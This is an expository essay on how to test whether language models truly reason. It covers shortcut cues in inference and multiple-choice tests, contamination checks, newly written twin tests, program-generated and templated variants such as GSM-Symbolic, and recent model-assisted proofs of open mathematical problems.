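A low partial-input score doesn't prove that a test is free of shortcuts, because a classifier that sees only the second sentence cannot find a cue that involves both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected a cue of this kind. Among MultiNLI's training items in which every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, the second followed from the first in 2,158 cases and did not in 261. A model could do well by checking for shared words and ignoring their order.

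HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a test built around three such rules of thumb. It has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The rule being tested gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on that dataset and was then tested on HANS, where guessing would get 50%.

| Rule of thumb: the first sentence implies... | Example where the rule fails | BERT, rule works | BERT, rule fails |
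|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent: any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

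These scores are stronger evidence than a partial-input baseline, because BERT saw both sentences and its answers still followed the cue when the cue was wrong. The horse Hans likewise kept tapping to 14 when Pfungst signalled the wrong sum. The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Online workers got 76% of a sample right, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, while three people with linguistics backgrounds got 97%. But the workers did about equally well on both halves, so difficulty alone does not explain BERT's uneven scores.

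When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to almost 100% on every part of the test, but it had not necessarily learned the grammar. In one variation, they left out passive sentences that imply the second sentence in the pair ("The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors") and kept those that do not. BERT then got none of the missing kind right, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive sentence never implies the sentence paired with it.

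### A success that disappeared

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a test on which BERT seemed to do surprisingly well. Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, meaning unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run got 77%, three points below the average for people with no training in the task.

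BERT's best run still answered 71% of the questions correctly with the claim and the reason hidden. One cue was the word "not". When only one of the two warrants contained it, that warrant was right 61% of the time.

Niven and Kao could remove the cues because reversing an item's claim also reverses its answer. If the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, for example, the warrant about redirecting to Google becomes the right one. They added a copy of each item with the claim reversed, so every warrant is right once and wrong once, and a model that uses only the warrants can't score above 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the balanced set, and its best run got 53%.

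They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The evidence for this is very strong for BERT trained on these data. But the 1,210 training items were few and full of cues, so the result is little help in judging what the same model could have learned from better ones.

### Later models on the inference tests

In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT trained in the ordinary way still got between 1% and 10% right on the HANS items where the rules of thumb fail. Stronger models trained on similar data do far better. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists 98.95% for Google's T5-11B and 98.48% for Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-Base on the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

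Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, tested ten models that learned the task from eight examples in the prompt. GPT-4 got 97% right on questions where the rules work and 64% where they fail. Asking for a written analysis of the grammar first lowered the scores of eight of the ten models on questions where the rules fail. GPT-4 fell to 58%, and an early version of GPT-3 fell from 82% to 2%. The same GPT-3 version rose from 56% to 99% on questions where the rules work, so with written steps it was answering "follows" to nearly everything.

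Some apparent failures come from the tests themselves. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly on several inference tests with no examples in the prompt, but much better with just one. They also read 40 of the largest Llama model's errors on MultiNLI and found that the right label was open to some interpretation in every case. None of these models is current. New tests can also repeat the faults of old ones. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that sentences written by language models also give their labels away.

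### Answer options without the question

The wrong options in a multiple-choice test are invented, and they may look less natural than the right one. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the options from three tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models beat the best score possible from always choosing the same answer position, by up to 33 percentage points. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports a score of 51% on MMMU-Pro, a test about images with ten options per question, when neither the image nor the question was shown.

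A model prompted with only the answer options can miss cues that it would learn to use if trained on them. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, a small Qwen model scored only 23% when prompted this way, less than after training. A low score from prompting alone is therefore weak evidence that a test is free of such cues.

Discarding every question that one model can answer from the options alone can leave many that other models can still answer that way. Ovcharov filtered the judges' exam like this, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Seeing only the answer options, Haiku scored 38.3% on all 11,990 questions and 20.4% on the 8,128 that remained after filtering. On the remaining questions, also seeing only the options, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Ovcharov found no sign that the models did this by remembering the published exam.

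One question from the exam suggests how they did it. It asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the right option is to carry out minor everyday transactions. A wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows the Civil Code can recognise the real legal phrase without seeing the question. A model that answers this way doesn't use the question, but it does need some knowledge of law. Ovcharov also tested LEXam, a law test whose options are labels such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question. Scores on that test fell to chance.

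In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) looked for such methods in models' written reasoning. They gave 12 models only the options from three tests, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a school science test. The researchers then read 180 pieces of reasoning from three of the models. Some pieces relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed a question and then got the ARC answer right, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it got the answer wrong. This difference suggests that the guessed questions played a part in the answers, although written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer.

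### Whether the model uses the shortcut

A high partial-input score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model uses it when given the whole question. Similarly, a student who could guess many answers from the options alone may still read the questions.

Testing whether a model uses a cue requires a further control that keeps the cue the same but changes the right answer. For example, two questions can share the same options but have different right answers. A model that chooses by the options alone will give the same answer to both, so it can get at most one right. BERT failed on a balanced set that Niven and Kao built on this principle.

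Later models passed a similar control. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, assembled 820 such questions from commonsense tests known for high options-only scores. They found no sign that any of 12 language models relied on the options alone when it could also see the question. Options-only scores were high in both cases, but the controls led to opposite conclusions, so the scores alone could not have distinguished the two cases.

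Changing a single answer option can serve as a control. In one ARC question about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle. To find out whether the model also picks the odd one out when it can see the question, a tester would show it the altered question in full and see whether it picks the stove.

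### "None of the other answers"

Another approach is to remove the right answer. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (IEEE Access), Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) replaced the right option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became right. A model could no longer recognise the answer by its association with the question, and had to reject every other option. Each of the 16 models lost between 10% and 93% of its original score. The models trained to reason lost much less than most of the others.

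*None of the Others* (2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the scores for each model. Scores fell by an average of 57% on MMLU, a public test of 57 subjects, and by 50% on university entrance questions that had never been published, so memorised questions can explain only part of the drop. These are some of the English MMLU results. The last column is calculated from the scores and leaves out the 25% that guessing would earn.

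| Model | Original | Right option replaced | Loss | Loss of the score above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (reasoning) | 72% | 60% | 17% | 26% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 89% | 65% | 27% | 38% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 28% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% | all of it |

Llama-2-7B started only slightly above chance and lost most of that margin, yet by the ordinary measure it looks about as robust as o3-mini. The two reasoning models still do best after the correction.

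Sánchez Salido and colleagues read the losses as a sign that models depend on recall, but the new format may also be harder in itself, because rejecting three options takes more knowledge than recognising one. Suppose a student has an 80% chance of recognising the right answer and an 80% chance of rejecting any particular wrong option. With the same knowledge, the student scores at least 80% on the original question but rejects all three wrong options only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time, if the three rejections are independent. People might show a similar drop, but the researchers did not test any.

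The wording of the new option may also lower scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% it would get by guessing, so it must have been avoiding the new option or been drawn to the wrong ones. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "none of the others" is common in exams but seldom right, and a model may have learned that. A model that avoids the phrase could score badly on this test even if it can reason about the subject. The models were also not asked to write out their steps, but the reasoning models do so anyway, which may account for some of their advantage.

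A fairer version would also put the phrase in place of wrong options, for the same reason that Pfungst left the blinders on when the questioner was in view. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) did this with 27 models. In questions with k options, "No other option is correct" replaced the right answer in one question out of k and a wrong answer in the rest. Always picking the phrase therefore scored no better than guessing at random.

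They also measured how much a model gains from seeing options. If it answers 60% of questions correctly with no options, it should get 70% with four, because it can guess on the remaining 40%. A model that gets 80% has gained 10 points more than guessing would give it. Large models that reasoned after seeing the options often made such gains, while models that had to finish reasoning before seeing them scored about as well as they did without options. With the fairer "no other option" format, the gap between reasoning models and the rest narrowed. Sánchez Salido and colleagues, who always made their phrase the right answer, had found that the gap between the reasoning models and a strong ordinary model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet widened.

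## Testing whether the model has met the questions before

Even a test without giveaway options or telltale words can measure reasoning poorly, because the model may have seen the questions in training. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers, exact or paraphrased, in a model's training data. It happens easily because developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where people post the best-known tests and their worked solutions.

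### Recalling an item, a paraphrase or a method

GSM8k, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, includes this one: "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week." The question is how many pages he writes in a year, and the answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. A model could get it right by recalling any of these:

- The exact item: the training data contained this problem with 624 beside it.
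- A paraphrase: the data contained the same problem in other words, with the same answer.
- A method: the data contained other problems about things that people do several times a week, and the solutions multiplied the quantities together and then by 52.

If the model recalled the question or a paraphrase of it, its right answer is no evidence of reasoning. The model may still be able to reason, just as a student who has seen the exam paper may be able to do the sums. Recalling a method does not count against reasoning, because the model still has to recognise that the method fits and apply it to new numbers. The evidence for reasoning then depends on how widely the model can apply the method.

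An evaluator needs to know both whether the questions were in the training data and whether that raised the score. Most checks address only one of these.

### Searching for copies

A developer can search its training data for runs of words that also occur in a test. Outsiders usually can't see the data, so they search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, nine from each of its 57 subjects. They entered the start of each question into a search engine and flagged the question if the top five results contained both the right answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word runs. They flagged 13.8% of the questions.

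An overlap search misses paraphrases and translations. A web page that says James posts three pages to each of two friends every Monday and Thursday gives away the answer without sharing any eight-word run with the original question. The search can also produce false positives, because a matching web page may not have been in a particular model's training data.

Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination added about 4 points to MMLU scores. They multiplied a typical accuracy, the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04), so the figure doesn't measure what any model gained. Comparing scores on flagged and unflagged questions would be more direct, though widely copied questions may also be easier.

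### Asking the model to complete a question

Another check is to hide part of a question and ask the model to supply it. Reddy M and Karmakar tried two versions on six models. In one they hid a wrong answer option, told the model which option was right, and asked for the hidden text. In the other they blanked out the longest substantial word in the question. Five of the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 13% to 21% of the time and the hidden word 50% to 62% of the time. The researchers counted a half match with the option as a sign of memory, flagged 72.5% of the questions on average, and concluded that the models had memorised the vast majority of the questions.

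These results don't support so strong a conclusion. Reddy M and Karmakar compared the models with a program that picks words at random from the vocabulary, which would almost never be right. But a language model can often predict a missing word from its context, even in text it has never seen. If the visible options are 2, 4 and 8, it can guess that the hidden one is 16. A better comparison would test the models on newly written questions in the same style, with the same kinds of gap. Only a higher score on the original questions than on the new ones would suggest memory, and they report no such control. Reproducing a long, arbitrary wrong option exactly is much better evidence of memory than filling in a single word.

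The check can also miss contamination, because a model may have learned which answer goes with a question without being able to reproduce the question's wording.

### The 2026 audit's reworded questions

A third experiment in the same audit tested whether familiar wording affected scores. GPT-4o rewrote 100 MMLU questions from six subjects in two ways. The paraphrases used different words, and the indirect versions described people or things by an associated fact instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 0.615 on the originals to 0.545 on the indirect versions.

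| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Llama and Qwen each lost nearly 15 points, together about 70% of the total fall. Those losses are large enough to take seriously, but a change of 3 or 4 points is a difference of only three or four questions.

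Memory is one explanation for the losses. Another is that the indirect questions are harder, since a reader must first work out who or what the description refers to. GPT-4o may also have changed the meaning of some questions, and Reddy M and Karmakar don't mention having people check them. The paraphrases don't require working out a description, yet Llama and Qwen still lost more than 13 points on them, which fits the memory explanation better.

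The researchers also argue that scores fell most in the subjects with the most contamination, but the match is loose. Ethics scores fell by 19.8 points, although ethics belongs to the humanities, which had the lowest contamination rate in the web search. Mathematics scores fell by only 5.1 points, although mathematics belongs to the group with the highest rate. The breakdown by subject also gives an original average of 0.660, not 0.615, an unexplained discrepancy that would make the fall 11.5 points instead of 7.

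DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 29.2% on the original questions, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, while the other five models averaged 68%. In the completion test it never reproduced a hidden option or word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of half matches, at 76.6%. Reddy M and Karmakar explain this as "distributed memorization", meaning that the model stored what the questions were about but not their wording. But that doesn't fit its low score, since a model that had stored the content of MMLU should do well on it.

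A fault in the scoring seems more likely. If the scoring program took the model's long reasoning as its answer, it would often miss the chosen letter and never find an exact match, but the long text would easily contain half the words of a hidden option. That one fault could produce all three odd results. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller relative, got 72% on MMLU questions in the "none of the others" study, which also suggests that 29.2% does not reflect what the model knew. Reading a few dozen of the raw responses would probably show whether the scoring was at fault.

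### A newly written twin of GSM8k

A more direct way to measure the effect of contamination is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k. Its new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. Paid writers saw three GSM8k problems of a given difficulty and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without using a language model. Other workers solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. They then selected problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

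"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" reports unusually careful checks that its new test matched GSM8k. People who saw four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models that could not have trained on GSM8k, because they predate its release, did about equally well on both tests.

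Some of the models tested in 2024 scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and the French company Mistral's models did worse on them, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models scored about the same and some Claude models did slightly better. With about 1,200 questions in each test, chance alone could produce a gap of 3 points for a model that scores 80%. A small drop in one model is therefore weak evidence that it had met the questions before, but similar drops across a whole family are hard to explain by chance.

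Even the models whose scores dropped could solve problems they had not seen. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models can reason, just not as well as their GSM8k scores suggested. They think the leading models' scores may have held steady either because their developers kept test questions out of the training data more carefully or because the models were capable enough to do well without having seen them. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

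Leaked questions were probably not the only cause of the drops. The researchers measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k, on the assumption that a model assigns more to text it has trained on. Models that assigned it more probability tended to drop further, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their published training data, yet their scores hardly dropped. A developer can also fit a model to a test without leaking the questions, by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

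A twin test prevents a model from scoring well by remembering particular questions, but it keeps the old test's style, so any shortcut that works on that style still works. If most problems in both tests can be solved by combining the numbers in the order they appear, a model that does only that will score the same on both. GSM1k is also no longer a challenge. Its makers promised to publish it by June 2025 because they expected school arithmetic to be too easy by then to distinguish between new models.

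### Later questions and private ones

Questions written after a model's training data were collected can't have been in those data. Competitions provide new questions every year, and Apple's 2025 puzzle study compared models on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. But one year's exam may be harder than another's, so a lower score on the newer one needs to be compared with the scores of people who took both. New competition problems may also be close variants of old ones. Later rounds of training may have used data from after the published cutoff date, and a model that can search the web during the test may find the questions there.

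A private test stays useful for longer because its makers never publish the questions. But to test a company's models, they still have to send the questions to its servers. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies typically don't train on such data, but they kept some problems back in case GSM1k leaked that way. Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes or shortcuts.

Asking for a full proof is another safeguard, since remembering a final answer isn't enough to produce one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from experts in different fields. At least two had been open for years before the experts solved them. Proofs at this level are hard to mark, because it takes a specialist to tell whether one is right.

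### Problems generated by program

A program can write a fresh problem for every test and work out the answer. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) does this for 44 kinds of task, from adding lists of numbers to Sudoku and logic-grid puzzles. For each problem, the program picks settings such as the length of a list, fills in the details at random, and finds the solution. If a problem has several valid solutions, the program lists them all and accepts any. It also leaves out problems whose solutions would be too long for the model to write.

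Evaluators can make memorised answers unlikely to help by generating test problems at random from a very large set. If a generator can produce 10^15 different problems, and fewer than 10^12 of them are in the training data, a randomly generated problem has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of those in the training data.

That argument depends on the problems being substantially different. The researchers make some of their new Sudokus by swapping digits, so that every 3 becomes a 7 and every 7 a 3. Anyone who knew the solution to the old grid could solve the new one by making the same swap. Their count also includes random settings, and many settings can lead to the same problem. For example, the task of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another gives only nine problems for boards from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12, unless the generator adds starting conditions.

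Srivastava and colleagues say that their defence works only against exact copies, and they count learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning. That is reasonable, but it means a high score on generated problems shows only that the model can carry out a known kind of procedure, not that it could devise one.

On the hardest tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56%, Qwen2.5-72B 33% and Llama-3.3-70B 27%. None of these models is current. The problems are also harder than those on public tests, so the low scores don't show that the models' better results on public tests came from memory. GPT-5's overall accuracy was about 17% lower without tools such as code execution. Testers should report whether the model could use tools, because solving a Sudoku by writing a program shows that a model can program a solution, but not that it can follow the steps itself.

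### Open problems

The strongest check against recall is an unsolved problem, because the model has no finished answer to remember. The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a slightly better grid and conjectured that no arrangement could reach n^(1+δ) pairs for any fixed δ above zero as n grows.

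In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model disproved this. OpenAI (2026) describes a proof that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Nine mathematicians discuss the result in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026). Most people had believed Erdős's conjecture, so a model that repeated the usual opinion would have tried to prove it. That opinion was a misleading cue, like the false signals Pfungst gave the horse Hans, but unlike Hans, the model did not follow it.

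A problem should count as open only if nobody has solved it, and a list of open problems can miss a published solution. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, had called earlier claims about GPT-5 "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*. GPT-5 had found published solutions that his site did not list. The unit distance problem is very unlikely to have a forgotten solution, because so many specialists had worked on it.

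The Riemann hypothesis is a still stronger case. This 1859 conjecture concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

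The next day, Lean users certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the files compile and prove exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check that also found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones.

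Claude had no finished proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to recall. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a different proof without AI, and had shared a draft with other mathematicians months earlier. But Masullo himself says the draft, which is more than 900 pages long, is far from ready, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

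These proofs rule out the view that language models can only repeat answers they have seen. They are also very unlikely to be lucky guesses, because guessing has practically no chance of producing a long valid proof.

### Guidance, borrowed methods and failed attempts

The computer checks can't show who thought of a proof, because they would give the same result whoever had written it. For the unit distance problem, the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in the *Remarks* that no human intervened after OpenAI trained the model and gave it the problem. The Riemann proof was a collaboration. Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right analogy, and that Claude then went far ahead of him. His account is good evidence that Claude contributed a great deal, but it doesn't show whether Claude would have found the approach alone.

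Both proofs also use existing mathematics. The tools in the unit distance proof were well known in algebraic number theory, and Melanie Matchett Wood complains that the model's paper failed to cite closely related work. People's proofs borrow methods too, so it is more useful to ask how much the model still had to find. Gowers suggests measuring this by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample, and another would be to try a sequence of increasingly complex number systems. He guesses that the full set would be fairly short.

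A short list of hints can still be hard to find. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample with similar tools and failed. Sawin explains that in the most natural generalisation of Erdős's grid, changing the number system brings no visible improvement, so nothing encourages a mathematician to go on. The model had to choose a less natural version and carry it through. This took more than fitting new numbers into a remembered method, though it may not amount to inventing a new theory. It is too early to judge the Riemann proof in the same way. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still leaves thirteen of the steps unproved.

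Judging a model's reliability requires knowing how many problems it attempted. Quanta Magazine writes that the OpenAI model solved its problem "in one shot", but OpenAI had run it on a collection of Erdős problems. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 300 open problems. It then has a 95% chance of solving at least one (1 − 0.99^300), and a report of that one success would leave out the 299 or so failures. Wood makes the same point about unpublished wrong proofs, and expects that it will often be easier for models to produce a convincing proof than a correct one. If people or a checking program must pick the correct proof out of many wrong ones, they are doing part of the work of solving the problem.

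Selection is less of a worry when someone names the problem beforehand. Bloom had put the unit distance problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems a month before the model solved it, and people had for many years named the Riemann hypothesis as a landmark for AI. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude, asked to resolve the hypothesis, had failed but proved a related result along the way.

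Neither proof shows much about how models handle ordinary questions. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In mathematics a computer can also discard the model's mistakes, which it can't do with most everyday questions. To find out how often a model reasons correctly about contracts or medical histories, a tester still needs to choose a large sample of such questions in advance and count every failure.

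## Changing names, numbers and wording while the solution stays the same

A tester who suspects that a model remembers a test can write same-solution variants, which change the names, numbers or wording of the questions but can still be solved by the original method. A model that works out its answers should do about as well on the variants as on the originals, while one that remembers the original answers will be wrong when new numbers change the answer.

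### Turning a problem into a template

In one GSM8k problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. A tester can make this a template by replacing the name and numbers with blanks, so that a person writes a p-page letter to f friends t times a week, and the answer is p × f × t × 52. A program then fills the blanks at random and computes each answer. If p and f range from 2 to 9 and t from 2 to 5, there are 256 sets of numbers, and 40 names turn these into 10,240 questions.

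The tester also has to add conditions that keep the problem sensible. For example, if children share sweets equally, the number of sweets must be a multiple of the number of children, or the answer could be a fraction, such as 6.4 sweets each. Faulty variants can lower a model's score even if it reasons well.

When a model gets the original right but fails many of the variants, its wrong answers often suggest why. With 7 pages, 9 friends and 4 letters a week, the right answer is 13,104. A model that answers 624 has probably remembered the original answer, and one that multiplies by 12 instead of 52 has used the wrong method. But a model that writes 7 × 9 × 4 × 52 and gets 13,014 has found the right method and made a mistake in the arithmetic, which is harder here than with 3, 2 and 2.

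Changing the numbers in a problem tests arithmetic as well as method. Even numbers of the same size may not be equally easy, since Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J calculated more accurately with common numbers than with rare ones. A tester can check whether arithmetic is causing the errors by asking the model to do the multiplication as a separate question, or by giving it a calculator.

A model that does equally well on all the variants may still be relying on a stored recipe, because multiplying the three numbers together and then by 52 solves all 10,240 questions. Its success doesn't show whether it would notice a change that made the recipe wrong.

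### Apple's templates for school arithmetic

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), a group mostly at Apple. They turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, which gave them 50 test sets with one version of every problem in each. They kept the numbers close to the original range to test logic more than calculation, and they report that models could still do arithmetic accurately in the range they used. They also read ten versions of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

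The study covered 25 models, from open models with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The prompt normally included eight worked examples, and the model picked its most probable token at each step, so differences between question sets came from the questions, not from random sampling.

Scores varied from set to set. Google's Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini the gap was about 15 points. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the 100 original problems was above the centre of the scores on the 50 sets of variants. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

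The drop from originals to variants was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, and larger for Gemma2-9B, the Phi-3 models and Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model from Mistral. Phi and Mistral models had also scored lower on GSM1k, a newly written set of questions matched to GSM8k, than on GSM8k itself, while the leading GPT models scored about the same on both. The two tests replaced the original questions by different methods, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that those questions favoured the Phi and Mistral models.

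Mirzadeh and colleagues went further and suggested that current language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning, and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. One reason they gave was that scores varied between sets, which they wouldn't expect from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics. But any test with a limited number of questions produces some variation by chance, so the argument depends on how much of the variation chance can explain.

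### How much scores vary by chance

Suppose a model answers 95% of all possible versions correctly, and each set contains 100 versions drawn at random. Its score on a set will typically differ from 95% by about 2.2 percentage points, which is the standard deviation, √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100). For a model that answers 80% correctly, the standard deviation is 4 points.

With 50 sets, the gap between the best and worst averages about 4.5 standard deviations, because it compares the two extremes. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points for the 95% model and 18 points for the 80% model. The gaps of 12 and 15 points in GSM-Symbolic are no larger than expected from a model that gets about 80% of problems right.

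These estimates are somewhat high because they assume that every problem is equally hard for the model. If it always solves some templates and always fails others, its score will vary less. But the score will stay constant only if the model gets either every version of each template right or every version wrong. A child who understands the method but makes a careless mistake in one problem out of twenty would also score better on some sets than on others, so we learn little from the variation that we couldn't learn from the error rate.

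The same calculation explains why scores varied more between sets when Mirzadeh and colleagues made the problems harder by adding conditions. Average scores fell, and the spread between sets grows as accuracy falls towards 50%, whatever method the model uses. For sets of 100 questions, the standard deviation is 2.2 points at 95% accuracy and 4.9 points at 60%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested instead that the wider spread was a sign of pattern matching becoming more difficult.

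The drop from originals to variants is better evidence, but the 25 results aren't independent, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers than the typical variant, nearly every model would have done better on them. If the results were independent and each model were equally likely to do better on either, the chance of at least 21 out of 25 doing better on the originals would be about 1 in 2,200, but that figure overstates the strength of the evidence.

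A tester can get more out of the same data by comparing each problem with its own variant. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 originals right and 72 of their variants:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 71 | 9 |
| Original wrong | 1 | 19 |

If the two scores came from unrelated sets of questions, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 6 points, and a difference of 8 points or more would happen by chance about 18% of the time. A paired comparison leaves out the 90 problems with the same result both times. Of the ten that changed, nine went from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Pairing makes the evidence stronger because it removes the differences in difficulty between problems.

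Many versions of the same problem can also make a result seem more certain than it is. The 100 templates with 50 versions each amount to 5,000 questions, and the usual formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.3 points for a model that gets 95% of them right. But if the model always solves 95 of the templates and always fails the other five, another 100 templates might include two that it can't solve, or eight. In that case, its score is no more precise as an estimate of how well it does school arithmetic in general than a score on 100 unrelated questions, which would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

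The remedy is to treat each template as a cluster. A program draws 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and averages the scores on all versions of the drawn templates. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of those averages gives a realistic margin of error.

### Adding a clause that changes nothing

Chance can't explain the most quoted result in GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement to each problem that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

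Every model Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did worse on these problems. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and Phi-3-mini's score dropped by more than 65%. They concluded that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them. For example, models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

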